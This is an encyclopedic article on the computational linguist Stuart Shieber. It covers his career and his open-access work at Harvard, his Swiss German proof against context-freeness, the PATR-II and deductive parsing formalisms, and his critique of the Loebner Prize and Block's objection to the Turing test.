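# Stuart Shieber: career, formal grammars, the Turing test and neural language models

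## Education, career and collaborators

Stuart M. Shieber is a computational linguist at Harvard University, where he has been the James O. Welch, Jr. and Virginia B. Welch Professor of Computer Science since 2002. Computational linguistics is the study of human language with the methods of computer science. Some of the work is engineering, which produces techniques for machine translation and speech recognition. The rest is closer to mathematics and linguistics, and concerns what kind of system a human language is and how much computation it takes to process one. Shieber has done both kinds of work, and has also written for philosophers about what would justify calling a machine intelligent.

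A few terms recur in his work. A grammar formalism is a precise notation for writing a language's grammar so that a computer can process it. Parsing means using such a grammar to work out the structure of a sentence. Given "the nurse examined the patient with the stethoscope", a parser should find two structures, one in which the nurse uses the stethoscope and one in which the patient has it. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word or to whole texts, and a neural language model computes them with a trained neural network. The Turing test is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge a machine by whether a questioner can tell its conversation from a person's.

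### Education and posts

Shieber received an AB in applied mathematics from Harvard in 1981. He told the journalist Richard Poynder in *The OA Interviews* (2012) that his path into language research was "more or less accidental": after college he found a programming job at the Artificial Intelligence Center of SRI International, a large research firm in California, and SRI happened to put him on projects in natural-language processing, which aims to get computers to handle ordinary language. He was a research computer scientist there from 1981 to 1989, according to his curriculum vitae. From 1983 he was also a research fellow at Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information.

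While at SRI, he spent a year studying linguistics at Stanford without enrolling for a degree, then did a PhD there in computer science, which he finished in 1989. The title of his dissertation, *Parsing and Type Inference for Natural and Computer Languages*, pairs the analysis of English sentences with type inference, the step in which a computer works out what kind of data each part of a program handles before running it. According to Harvard University's *Overview* of his research, work of this kind revealed deep similarities between the formalisms that linguists had proposed for human languages and the rules for the static semantics of programming languages, the part of a program's meaning that a computer can check in advance.

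By the time Shieber received his doctorate in 1989, he had already published a proof, based on Swiss German, that context-free grammars, a simple and widely used class, cannot describe every human language. He had also published two books, one of them an introduction to unification, a way of merging partial descriptions of a phrase.

Harvard hired Shieber as an assistant professor in 1989 and promoted him to associate professor in 1993 and full professor in 1996. He became an affiliate of the linguistics department in 2016 and of the philosophy department in 2020. According to the Harvard Department of Philosophy's *Stuart Shieber* page, his philosophical interest is the basis on which people ought to attribute intelligence to artificial agents. He addressed a related question in November 1997, when he wrote the "No" answer in *The CQ Researcher*, a magazine of policy debates, on whether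 researchers would build a computer that duplicates human intelligence in the foreseeable future. He has been area chair for computer science since 2023, and the *Computer Science People* page of Harvard's School of Engineering and Applied Sciences still listed him first among the leadership in June 2026.

The US government named him a Presidential Young Investigator in 1991 and a Presidential Faculty Fellow in 1993. The second award went to only thirty people across science and engineering, according to Harvard University's *Brief Bio*. He later became a fellow of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in 2004, the Association for Computing Machinery in 2014 and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2017.

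The ACL named Shieber a Fellow for "significant contributions to constraint-based grammar formalisms, synchronous grammars, parsing algorithms" and for his work on the formal properties of human languages, according to Harvard SEAS's *Stuart Shieber named ACL Fellow*. A constraint-based grammar specifies conditions that a sentence's structure must meet, but not the order in which a computer checks them. A synchronous grammar builds two structures together, such as those of an English sentence and its French translation. The citation does not mention the Turing test or neural networks.

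His five books have a similar focus. *An Introduction to Unification-Based Approaches to Grammar* (1986) appeared in English, Spanish and French. With Fernando Pereira he wrote *Prolog and Natural-Language Analysis* (1987), on processing language in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. He edited *Foundational Issues in Natural Language Processing* (1991) with Peter Sells and Thomas Wasow. *Constraint-Based Grammar Formalisms* followed in 1992 and *The Turing Test* in 2004.

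### Collaborators and students

Pereira has been Shieber's most constant collaborator on grammar. Their 1984 paper treated grammar formalisms as computer languages with a semantics of their own. With Mary Dalrymple they worked on ellipsis, the omission of words that a listener can fill in, as in "Ann likes her job and Bill does too", which can mean that Bill likes his own job or Ann's. Yves Schabes, later of Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, co-wrote the first papers on synchronous tree-adjoining grammars with Shieber in 1990. A tree-adjoining grammar builds sentences from small pieces of tree structure, and the synchronous version builds two trees at once. Shieber, Schabes and Pereira wrote *Principles and implementation of deductive parsing* (1995), which treats parsing as a kind of logical proof.

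Shieber and Barbara Grosz, a colleague at Harvard, turned to software that works alongside people. They and Tamara Babaian described an assistant for writers in 2002. Grosz and Shieber were later part of a larger group that studied how a program can work out a student's plan from the student's actions in open-ended learning software. A good deal of Shieber's other work has little to do with language. He spent much of the 1990s working with Joe Marks and others on automated graphic design, including how to position place names on a map. He and Craig Silverstein used records of library use to predict which books a library could safely move to off-site storage.

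Alexander Rush first appears as Shieber's co-author in 2005, on a report about learning synchronous grammars. Ten years later, Rush, Shieber and Sam Wiseman were training systems to identify which earlier phrase a pronoun or noun phrase refers to. They later trained systems to generate text from tables of data. Starting in 2019, Shieber wrote several papers with Yonatan Belinkov on what neural networks learn about language and how they represent it.

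Academic Tree's user-edited page *Stuart M. Shieber* lists eight of his graduate students, including Andrew Kehler, Rebecca Hwa (2001), Wheeler Ruml (2002), Chung-chieh Shan (2005), and the two most recent, Heather Pon-Barry and Elif Yamangil (both 2013). Kehler published with him on pronouns in ellipsis, Ruml on search methods for hard combinatorial problems, and Pon-Barry on detecting a speaker's level of certainty from their voice.

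Lillian Lee, who is not on the list, finished her doctorate under Shieber in 1997 with a thesis on similarity-based approaches to language processing. She joined the Cornell faculty that year and is now a professor of computer science and information science there. She has served as co-editor-in-chief of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics*, a leading journal in the field. The ACL made both her and Shieber fellows in 2017.

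### The preprint archive

Lee and Kehler were early users of an archive of preprints, or papers not yet in print, that Shieber had just set up. In the early 1990s computational linguists were already sharing preprints by email and informal mailing lists. In April 1994 Shieber announced the archive in *Computation and Language E-Preprint Server* (Shieber 1994). It was fully automated, and anyone could reach it by email, by file transfer or through the then-new World Wide Web. It ran on computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which already hosted preprint archives for physicists.

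Shieber wrote the archive's first three papers by serial number, one of them with Schabes. *Authors and titles for May 1994* (1994), the archive's index for its second month, has 35 entries, and the first two are a paper by Lee with Ido Dagan and Pereira and a paper by Kehler. In 1998, according to the Computing Research Association (CRA), the organizers of a new Computing Research Repository for all of computer science planned to absorb the archive. Shieber sat on the repository's founding committee and became one of its moderators. His archive is now the Computation and Language section of arXiv, the preprint server that grew out of the Los Alamos system.

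### Open access at Harvard

Free preprints did not change the journals themselves. When Shieber arrived in 1989, Harvard put him on a series of library committees, for reasons he says he never understood. There he came to think that libraries had trouble paying for journals because of the way scholars publish. Researchers write and review articles without pay and sign the rights over to publishers. University libraries then buy the articles back at prices that readers never see.

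In 2005 Harvard's provost, Steven Hyman, set up a ten-person committee on scholarly publishing with Shieber as chair, according to SPARC, a coalition of research libraries that campaigns for open access (free online availability of research). Shieber also directed the Center for Research on Computation and Society from its founding in 2004 until 2008. In those years he worked with David Parkes, Michael Rabin and Christopher Thorpe to design online auctions that keep bids secret while letting participants verify that the outcome is correct.

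The committee drafted an open-access policy, and Shieber spent about two years presenting it to the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, whose members he described to Poynder as "smart, engaged, and, let's face it, a bit disputatious". He wrote the motion, as the Harvard Gazette (2008) reported, and the faculty passed it unanimously on 12 February 2008. Peter Suber, a leading advocate of open access, told Harvard Magazine's *Open Access* (2008) that it was the first university policy in the United States to make open access the default.

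An author owns the copyright in an article from the moment of writing it. Under Harvard OSC's *Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences Open Access Policy* (2008), each faculty member grants the university a "nonexclusive, irrevocable, paid-up, worldwide license" to that copyright. Because the license is nonexclusive, the author remains the owner and can still deal with a publisher. The license takes effect as soon as the copyright exists, before any contract with a journal, so a publisher that later acquires the copyright acquires it with Harvard's license attached. The university can then pass the same rights back to the author without anyone having to negotiate.

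Shieber contrasted the Harvard wording with the policy of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, which requires authors to keep enough rights when they sign with a publisher. An author who forgets may have no rights left to give. The Harvard wording makes the grant in the present tense, so authors keep the rights without having to act.

Shieber refused to call the policy a mandate because a faculty member can cancel the license for any article by asking for a waiver. He argued that no university can really impose a mandate. If a prestigious journal accepted an article by a junior professor who was soon up for tenure, but would publish it only free of Harvard's license, the professor would demand an exception from the dean, and the dean would give way. Since waivers exist in practice whatever the rules say, he thought it better to write them into the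 policy, which reassures the faculty and still makes the license the default. The early text had authors "request" a waiver. Some professors worried that a dean might refuse, so later versions have the author "direct" that the dean grant it.

The prediction about waivers held up. In 2012 Shieber roughly estimated that authors in Arts and Sciences had asked for them on about 5% of articles. But a license only permits the university to post an article, and somebody still has to provide a copy. The record on deposits was much weaker, and Poynder pressed him on it. Harvard's online repository, DASH, held around 9,600 items three years after its launch in 2009. That figure included theses and books, many papers older than the policy, and over 2,000 items from the medical school, which did not yet have a policy. Shieber conceded that the deposit rate was "far less than 100%", and Harvard was not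 measuring it. MIT, which did measure its rate, had about a third of the articles its faculty had published since it adopted a similar policy, while the NIH was getting 75%.

Suber argued in defense that a funder can withhold money from authors who fail to comply, whereas no university will dock a professor's salary over a missing manuscript. The University of Liège in Belgium had taken a middle course by considering only deposited papers in tenure and promotion decisions. Shieber thought this worth looking at but was wary, because the Harvard faculty had voted for wider access to their research and explicitly not for monitoring of their performance. The legal half of the design worked much as he intended, but filling the repository still depended on persuasion and staff time.

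Harvard has no single faculty body, so Shieber had to repeat his campaign for an open-access policy school by school. Eight of nine schools had a policy by the end of 2012, and the medical school adopted the last one in June 2014 (Harvard OSC, *Harvard Medical School Open Access Policy*, 2014). By 2012, about thirty institutions, including MIT and Duke, had copied the model.

Shieber did not expect repositories to be enough in the long run, since they depend on journals to organize peer review. He wanted journals that charge authors a fee and let everyone read for free. He argued that subscription journals hardly compete on price, because a reader who needs one article cannot make do with another, whereas an author can usually choose among several journals and will notice what they charge. In 2009 he co-founded the Compact for Open-Access Publishing Equity, whose member universities agree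 to pay such fees for authors with no other funding. Three years later it had only 17 signatories, and Harvard's own fund had paid for nine articles. Shieber had called the scheme a safety net, useful even when nobody falls into it. Poynder doubted that such small sums would persuade any publisher to change its business.

Harvard created an Office for Scholarly Communication (the "OSC" in the policy texts) in May 2008 to manage this work. Shieber was its first director and held the post for five years. Suber, who had advised him during the original campaign, succeeded him on 1 July 2013, as the Berkman Center announced in *Peter Suber to Direct Harvard's Office for Scholarly Communication* (2013).

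## Formal grammars: Swiss German, unification and parsing

### The question about context-free grammars

Shieber's proof about Swiss German, published while he was at SRI, settled whether context-free grammars can describe every human language, a question the linguist Noam Chomsky had left open in 1956. A context-free grammar consists of rules that each rewrite a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. One rule might rewrite S (sentence) as NP VP, a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Another might rewrite NP as Det N, a determiner such as "the" followed by a noun, and further rules replace Det and N with words. A language is context-free if a context-free grammar can generate all its sentences and nothing else.

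Chomsky's hierarchy places context-free languages between regular languages and the more complex context-sensitive languages. A device with a fixed amount of memory can recognize a regular language, while the rules of a context-sensitive language may depend on neighboring symbols. The position of human language in this hierarchy matters in practice because computers can parse context-free languages efficiently, but languages higher in the hierarchy can be much harder to parse.

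Chomsky had asked whether context-free grammars could describe every natural language, and by 1980 most linguists believed they could not. In *Natural Languages and Context-Free Languages* (1982), Pullum and Gazdar rejected all five published arguments for this view. Because there are infinitely many context-free grammars, a valid argument has to rule out all of them, not just show that one fails.

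Chomsky had argued in 1963 that English forbids sentences like "That one is wider than this one is WIDE" because the two adjectives must differ, and that no context-free grammar can enforce such a difference. Pullum and Gazdar replied that the sentence is grammatical (Chomsky had later defended a similar one) and wrote a context-free grammar that does enforce a difference between two strings. Jon Elster's argument used sentences that list the first n digits of pi, where the number of digits listed must match n. But a speaker who announces six random integers and lists five has miscounted without breaking a rule of English. Arguments from "respectively" had the same weakness, since a mismatch between the names and the descriptions makes such a sentence confusing but not ungrammatical.

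Paul Postal's argument from Mohawk was harder to dismiss. A Mohawk verb can absorb the noun of its object, and Postal held that when the object also appears separately, the two nouns must be exact copies, however long they are. Pullum and Gazdar found a possessive construction in which the two nouns need not match. The strings Postal had to exclude were therefore grammatical, though their meanings were absurd.

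Dutch came closest. In some subordinate clauses, all the nouns come before all the verbs, and the first noun belongs to the first verb, the second to the second, and so on. But Dutch nouns do not show which verb they belong to. As Kallmeyer (2011) explains in *Natural Languages and CFG*, the visible pattern is roughly some number of nouns followed by the same number of verbs, which a context-free grammar can easily produce.

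### The proof from Swiss German

Swiss German has the same word order as Dutch, but its nouns carry case, a marking that depends on the verb. The verb for "help" takes an object in the dative case, such as *em Hans*. The verbs for "let" and "paint" take the accusative, which for Hans would be *de Hans*. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence Against the Context-Freeness of Natural Language*, gave this clause, which means "we let the children help Hans paint the house":

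| mer | d'chind | em Hans | es huus | lönd | hälfe | aastriiche |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | the children (accusative) | Hans (dative) | the house (accusative) | let | help | paint |

Lines drawn from each object to its verb would cross, a pattern linguists call a cross-serial dependency. If *de Hans* replaces *em Hans*, speakers reject the clause and say that "Hans" is in the wrong case.

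The proof uses longer sentences of the same type. They begin with *Jan säit das mer* ("Jan says that we"), followed by any number of *d'chind* and then any number of *em Hans*. They continue with *es huus haend wele* ("the house have wanted"), then any number of *laa* ("let"), any number of *hälfe* ("help") and finally *aastriiche*. When each repeatable part appears once, the sentence means "Jan says that we have wanted to let the children help Hans paint the house."

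Shieber replaced *d'chind* with the letter a, *em Hans* with b, *laa* with c and *hälfe* with d. The three stretches of fixed wording became w, x and y, and every other word became z. He then kept only the strings that consist of w, some a's, some b's, x, some c's, some d's and y, in that order. This filter is a regular language and does not require any of the numbers to match, but the case rules of Swiss German require as many a's as c's and as many b's as d's. Dropping w, x and y leaves strings of the form aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ, where m and n can be any numbers.

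Mathematicians already knew that a context-free language stays context-free when its words are consistently replaced with letters, or when only the strings that fit a regular pattern are kept. So if Swiss German were context-free, aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ would be too. Filtering by a regular pattern is essential because a context-free language can contain a set of strings that is not context-free. For example, the set of all strings of a's and b's is regular, and therefore context-free, but the strings in it that consist of some sequence written twice do not form a context-free language.

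No context-free grammar generates exactly the strings aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ. A context-free rule can keep the counts of two symbols equal by adding them together, one on each side of whatever comes between them, so context-free grammars can generate nested patterns such as aᵐbⁿcⁿdᵐ. In the Swiss German pattern, the pairs interlock. The formal proof uses the pumping lemma, a theorem that applies to every context-free language. For each such language there is a number k such that any string in the language with at least k letters contains two pieces, not both empty, within a stretch of at most k letters. These pieces can be repeated together any number of times, or removed, and the result is still in the language.

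Kallmeyer and Bladier (2018), in *Parsing Beyond CFG*, apply the lemma to the string aᵏbᵏcᵏdᵏ. A stretch of k letters cannot contain both a's and c's, or both b's and d's. Repeating the pieces therefore adds letters of one kind without adding their partners, and the string no longer fits the pattern. A computer has checked this step in linglib, a library of machine-readable linguistics, but the entry, *Shieber (1985)*, states the two facts about replacing and filtering without proving them.

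### What the proof assumes

Shieber's argument depended on four claims about Swiss German. First, all the verbs in a clause can follow all the noun phrases. Second, speakers accept such clauses when both groups are sorted by case. Third, the number of verbs that take a given case must equal the number of noun phrases in that case. Fourth, a clause can contain any number of verbs. He assumed nothing about the structure or meaning of the sentences, whereas the 1982 argument about Dutch by Joan Bresnan and colleagues depended on which tree structures a linguist assigns to the clauses.

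Shieber discussed several possible objections to the claims, including that the data might be wrong. He had interviewed four native speakers of the Zürich dialect separately, asking each to judge 62 clauses in shuffled order. All four agreed on the vast majority of the clauses. He admitted that this was not a controlled experiment and left readers to form their own opinion.

Swiss German also allows other word orders, including one that puts *hälfed* ("helped") directly after *em Hans*. The filter removes these, so they don't affect the proof. The proof would fail only if some order permitted the wrong case, and the speakers Shieber consulted rejected the wrong case in every order he tried. The proof also holds if speakers can sometimes leave out an object, so that a clause has more verbs than nouns. It then has to cover shortening the test string as well as lengthening it, and the pattern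 still breaks.

Shieber addressed the possible objection that case belongs to meaning rather than grammar. An objection of this kind had defeated the argument from "respectively". He answered that a critic would have to show that a verb's meaning fully predicts the case it takes. He could find no consistent difference in meaning between verbs that take the dative and verbs that take the accusative, and the speakers he consulted called the bad clauses ungrammatical rather than strange.

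The claim about length is the only one that interviews with speakers cannot establish. Judgments weaken much beyond three levels of embedding, and if Swiss German stopped at five levels, or even a hundred, it would be context-free. Shieber rejected such a limit, writing "Down this path lies tyranny," because the same reasoning would make every human language finite. He relied on an idealization in which a grammar describes what people could say with unlimited memory and patience. Pullum and Gazdar had accepted the same idealization when they discussed Mohawk, so they could hardly refuse it here. A reader who does refuse it can reject the proof, but Chomsky's question then loses its interest, because every finite language is regular.

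Christopher Culy independently reached the same result as Shieber, publishing evidence from the vocabulary of Bambara, a West African language, in the same issue of the journal.

### Unification and PATR-II

Shieber warned against reading too much into the proof. The Swiss German clauses are not hard to process, since a computer can parse them in time proportional to their length. He suggested that the most revealing grammars might use a notation far more powerful than a context-free one, with the limits coming from the mechanisms people use to learn, parse and produce sentences. He was already working on such a notation, PATR-II, at SRI. It was named after an earlier system whose name stood for "Parse, Annotate, and TRanslate" (Shieber 1989, *Cl-Patr Reference Manual*).

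A context-free grammar treats a category such as NP as a single symbol. To make subjects agree with verbs, it needs one symbol for singular noun phrases and another for plural ones, with a rule for each, and every further distinction multiplies the symbols. In PATR-II a category is a bundle of labeled features, whose values can themselves be bundles. One rule covers every kind of agreement:

S → NP VP, where (NP agreement) = (VP agreement)

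The equals sign calls for unification, which merges two partial descriptions into one that holds all their information, or fails if they conflict. Suppose the subject is "the nurse", with agreement [number: singular, person: third], and the verb is "sleeps", with the same features. They unify, so the sentence is grammatical. The plural verb "sleep" has [number: plural], which conflicts with the subject's [number: singular], so unification fails and the parser rejects "the nurse sleep".

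Unification can also supply missing information. "The sheep" can be singular or plural, but in "the sheep sleeps" it is singular, because the merged description takes its number from the verb. The result contains everything in the two descriptions and nothing more, and their order does not affect it. A linguist can therefore write down what must be true of a sentence without deciding when the computer should check it.

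Shieber's *An Introduction to Unification-Based Approaches to Grammar*, a 1986 textbook reissued in 2003, uses PATR-II to introduce a family of formalisms that linguists had built around features and unification. PATR-II was simple enough to represent what they had in common.

### Restriction

PATR-II's flexibility made parsing harder. Earley's algorithm, a standard parsing method, moves through a sentence from left to right and predicts which phrases could begin at each position. For example, if it is looking for a sentence, it predicts a noun phrase, and from that a determiner. It never records the same prediction twice, so it soon runs out of new predictions with a context-free grammar, which has finitely many symbols, but it may continue forever with a PATR-II grammar, which can have infinitely many categories.

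In a 1985 conference paper, *Using Restriction to Extend Parsing Algorithms for Complex-Feature-Based Formalisms*, Shieber showed this with a toy grammar that counts the words of a string by nesting one feature inside another. To find a phrase of type T, the parser predicts a smaller T with one more layer of nesting, which leads it to predict another T with yet another layer. No two predictions are identical, so the parser keeps predicting forever without reading a word.

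One existing remedy was to give every phrase a simple category label and predict from the label alone. This stops the loop but discards useful information, so after a verb that takes only a noun phrase, the parser would still predict every kind of phrase that can follow any verb.

Shieber solved this by letting the grammar writer list a finite set of features that matter for prediction. The parser strips all other features before it predicts, a step he called restriction. Only finitely many stripped categories exist, so predictions must eventually repeat. In the counting grammar, if the list contains only the category label, the second round of predictions repeats the first and the parser moves on. The parser still finds every correct analysis, because a stripped prediction is more general than the ones it replaces. It also rejects incorrect analyses, because it still checks the full set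 of features when it joins phrases.

He tested four lists on five sentences of up to eleven words, counting the complete and partial phrases that the parser recorded. For the hardest sentence, the total fell from 812 with category labels alone to 100 with the richest list. Across the five sentences, the reduction ranged from 52% to 88% and was largest for the hardest sentence. The test was small and did not measure running time.

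Restriction guarantees that prediction will end, but not that parsing as a whole will. PATR-II is as powerful as a general-purpose computer, so without further limits on the grammar, a grammar writer can still create parsing problems that no method is certain to finish.

### Parsing as deduction

Shieber returned to prediction ten years later as part of a more general account of parsers. *Principles and Implementation of Deductive Parsing*, which Shieber, Schabes and Pereira circulated in 1994 and published in 1995, treated parsing as the search for a proof that a string of words is a sentence. The statements in the proof, called items, are claims about parts of the string. The axioms come from the words, and the parser's steps are rules of inference.

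Their example was "a program halts". Number the gaps between the words, so that "a" runs from 0 to 1, "program" from 1 to 2 and "halts" from 2 to 3. The item [NP, 0, 2] then states that the words between 0 and 2 form a noun phrase. A single rule of inference is enough for a simple parser: from [B, i, j] and [C, j, k], conclude [A, i, k], provided that the grammar has a rule A → B C. With a slightly simpler grammar than theirs, the proof has five lines:

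| Item | Reason |
|---|---|
| [Det, 0, 1] | "a" is a determiner |
| [N, 1, 2] | "program" is a noun |
| [VP, 2, 3] | "halts" can be a whole verb phrase |
| [NP, 0, 2] | from the first two lines, by NP → Det N |
| [S, 0, 3] | from [NP, 0, 2] and [VP, 2, 3], by S → NP VP |

The last item covers the whole string, so the string is a sentence. An ambiguous sentence would have more than one proof.

Different items and rules produce different parsers. A top-down parser uses items that list the phrases still needed after a given position. It begins with a whole sentence still needed at 0 and succeeds when nothing more is needed at 3. In Earley's algorithm, each item describes both what the parser has found and what it still expects. A single Prolog program can run all of these parsers because it needs only the list of axioms and rules. The three authors used it to try out parsers for several kinds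 of grammar. They acknowledged that many of the ideas were already familiar to logic programmers, and presented the common notation and the working program as their contribution.

The approach also separates the question of whether a parser's rules are correct from the question of what order a computer should apply them in. It explains why restriction is safe. Predictions in Earley's algorithm only save effort, and the items that describe phrases already found are enough to guarantee a correct answer, so a parser can make its predictions vaguer without risking a wrong answer.

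### Synchronous grammars

A parser finds the structure of a sentence, but translation also requires a structure in another language. In *Synchronous Tree-Adjoining Grammars* (1990), Shieber and Schabes paired the small trees of one grammar with those of another and linked the corresponding points. Whenever a derivation adds a tree at one end of a link, it must add the partner tree at the other end. In their example, the tree for "hates" has places for a subject and an object, each linked to a place in a logical formula. Adding "George" and "broccoli" produces both the English sentence and the formula hates(George, broccoli). The method also handles idioms, since the grammar can pair the whole phrase "kick the bucket" with the single meaning "die". For translation, the paired trees come from two human languages. The computer parses the source sentence and uses the links to build its translation.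 The links have no direction, so the same grammar can translate either way. Shieber later tightened the definition in *Restricting the Weak-Generative Capacity of Synchronous Tree-Adjoining Grammars* (1994) so that the two derivations had to correspond step by step, though he acknowledged that some difficult cases might need a looser match.

### Formal grammars beside neural networks

Most language systems are now neural networks that learn from text instead of using hand-written grammars. The Swiss German result still stands because it concerns languages, whatever machine processes them. Most researchers now place human languages in a "mildly context-sensitive" class, somewhat larger than the context-free one, and the Swiss German pattern remains a routine test for new formalisms. *Type-logical grammars and formal languages* (2026) handles it with two stacks, which are memories where only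 the most recent item can be removed. The a's go on one stack and the b's on the other, so the a's are accessible when the c's arrive. A context-free grammar in effect has only one stack, where the b's would lie on top of the a's and block access to them.

Researchers also use crossing patterns to study neural networks. In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) trained language models with built-in stacks on short sentences from invented languages, including simple Swiss German-style clauses. The models struggled to extend the crossing pattern to more complex clauses. They had only about 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers), so the result is weak evidence about large commercial models.

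Training on crossing patterns can nevertheless help a larger model learn English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a billion-parameter model first on strings of brackets in which the pairs may cross, then on ordinary text. It predicted text as accurately as a model without the bracket training, with a third less training material overall. In smaller models, properly nested brackets also helped, though less efficiently, while strings that repeated themselves did not improve prediction. Crossing alone therefore does not explain the benefit. Hu and colleagues attribute it to hierarchical structure of a kind that this type of network can learn reliably.

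## The Turing test: from refereeing a contest to an argument about proof

### The first Loebner Prize contest

On 8 November 1991, Boston's Computer Museum held what the organizers billed as the first real Turing test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theater equipment, had founded an annual prize for it, and a committee under the philosopher Daniel Dennett had spent almost two years planning the event. Shieber was one of several referees, stationed with the people competing against the programs.

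Turing's test allows the judge to raise any subject. The committee knew that no program of 1991 could handle that, so it limited each conversation to one topic and required judges to converse naturally, without "trickery or guile". Ten judges, recruited through a newspaper advertisement, talked to six programs and two people. The plan was for four people and about fifteen minutes per conversation, but rented computers failed and the press had deadlines, so the judges got about seven minutes. Each judge ranked the eight from least to most human and drew a line between the supposed machines and the supposed people.

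On average, the judges ranked both people above all the programs. The best program, by Joseph Weintraub, offered "whimsical conversation" and won $1,500. Five of the ten judges mistook it for a person. Three mistook Cynthia Clay, who was discussing Shakespeare, for a computer, and at least one of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him.

The program was crude and used the methods of ELIZA, a 1965 program that reacts to keywords and turns the user's own sentences into questions. When a judge mentioned the weather and said he was ready for some fun, it produced a stock line about the weather and asked why he needed to say he was ready for some fun. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, attributed its success to the chosen topic, whimsical conversation. Such talk is supposed to wander, so judges could attribute a nonsensical reply to whimsy and give the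 program credit for a lucky one. An earlier program, PARRY, had benefited in the same way by imitating a paranoid patient, whose irrelevant answers psychiatrists accepted as symptoms.

The rule against trickery also protected the program. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would expose it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting for the program to repeat it, then asking the same question several times, but the rule barred both methods. The equipment failure may also have added an error or two. The judges knew that at least two of the eight were people. Exactly two were, so a judge who called one of them a machine had to call some machine a person. Shieber still thought Weintraub deserved to win for finding the loophole.

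### Springs and airfoils

Shieber's larger complaint was that the prize should not exist in this form. He argued that a technology prize works when its purpose is clear and the task is just beyond what engineers can do. The Kremer prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1959, met both conditions, and the *Gossamer Condor* won it in 1977.

Shieber thought the Loebner Prize had no clear purpose, because restricting the topics of conversation removed the reason for the test. Turing chose conversation because it can turn to any field of human activity. The restrictions were also hard to apply. The referees debated whether a judge whose topic was Washington, DC, could ask about marmosets in the city's zoo, and one of them thought not. Shieber also argued that a narrower topic does not necessarily make the task simpler, just as a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers is no easier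 to build than one that multiplies all numbers.

To show what happens when a task is too hard, Shieber imagined an annual prize, founded in 1492, for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so the other contestants build bigger springs, and after twenty-five years the head of the committee announces that flight has made little progress. Robert Epstein, who organized the Boston contest, had said much the same about the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber replied that researchers had made a great deal of progress, but on basic questions whose answers would not yet help anyone win such a contest. In December 1992 Weintraub won again with the same strategy, this time on the topic "men vs. women".

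Shieber instead proposed a prize for discoveries, modeled on the Nobel prizes. A committee of thinkers from many fields would award it only when a result deserved it, after specialists had checked the work. He doubted that better rules could fix a contest that judged machines by their behavior, because any test easy enough for the machines of the day would reward tricks. As an example, he cited the government-sponsored Message Understanding Conferences, where entrants had moved from sophisticated language processing toward spotting keywords.

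Loebner replied to Shieber in *Why a Loebner Prize*. He argued that a yearly award lets contestants pursue long-term goals, because there will always be another contest, and that weak early winners encourage others to enter. He also argued that a serious attempt to fly with springs might have led to better coaches, noting that Mozart had complained in 1781 that his coach ride to Vienna hurt his backside. Research does have useful by-products, but this reply doesn't answer Shieber's point about incentives, since a prize that someone must win every year also rewards work that, like the springs, can win the contest without advancing its goal.

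The contest dropped its topic restriction in 1995, and Loebner himself called the restriction a "horrible rule" in a letter to Salon (2003). Contestants kept using the tricks, though. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, found recent contestants advising one another to invent zany characters, get the judges talking about themselves and use up time with long prepared replies.

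Shieber's view of such prizes had changed little by 2015, when he told *Science* that a competition should be "qualitatively beyond the current level of AI" but not so far beyond it as to resemble a prize for space flight in Leonardo da Vinci's time. He set out principles for AI competitions in *AI Magazine* the following year. Anthony Cohn, writing for the OECD, applied them to the Turing test and found that the full version failed the reasonableness requirement because it was too hard for the technology of the time.

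### The memorizing machine

What a machine would prove by passing the test is a separate question from whether the test makes a good contest. Shieber took it up in an anthology, *The Turing Test: Verbal Behavior as the Hallmark of Intelligence* (2004), which reprints Turing's paper and the main replies along with an essay of his own. The book also goes back to Descartes, who thought that observers can tell humans from animals by their use of language. Darren Abramson wrote in a review that the selections suggest Descartes and Turing might have agreed that passing the test is enough. William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Buffalo, predicted that the book would become the principal source on the subject.

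Shieber considered the strongest objection to be that of Ned Block, a philosopher then at MIT and another of the referees in Boston. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a judge could type at every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour. Programmers might base the replies on what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. The machine only looks up the next line, yet it would pass any one-hour test. Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its answers, and that behavior alone cannot show whether it is intelligent.

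Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, granted that such a machine is logically possible, and therefore that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he also took seriously the intuition of people who trust the test, who think intelligence is like fluency in Italian. It makes no sense to say that someone who has chatted for an hour in perfect Italian is faking fluency. People who reject the test think intelligence is more like a cold, which a child can fake because a cold has a hidden cause apart from its symptoms.

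Shieber accepted Block's demand for something more than good behavior and asked how much more was needed. A machine that types at random could, by extraordinary luck, produce an hour of good conversation, so an intelligent machine must also have a general capacity to reply sensibly. Block's machine has that capacity, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To exclude it, Shieber required the capacity to come without exponential storage, which amounts to forbidding the machine to memorize its answers. He then argued that a judge can establish through conversation alone that a machine meets both conditions.

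### From sampled conversations to a general capacity

The method comes from interactive proofs in theoretical computer science, in which a questioner tests a claim by asking repeated random questions and can make the chance of error as small as desired. Suppose a prover claims that two large networks of dots and lines differ in structure. The questioner secretly picks one at random, scrambles the positions of its dots and asks which network it came from. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always answer correctly. If they have the same structure, the scrambled copy matches both, and the prover can only guess. The chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024.

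To apply this idea to conversation, Shieber counted a machine as having the general capacity if it would reply sensibly to at least half of all possible sequences of questions, including those nobody will ever ask. He set the standard below perfection because people sometimes reply oddly too. The judge draws k sequences at random and passes the machine if it replies sensibly to more than three quarters of them. A false positive occurs when a machine below the one-half standard passes by chance.

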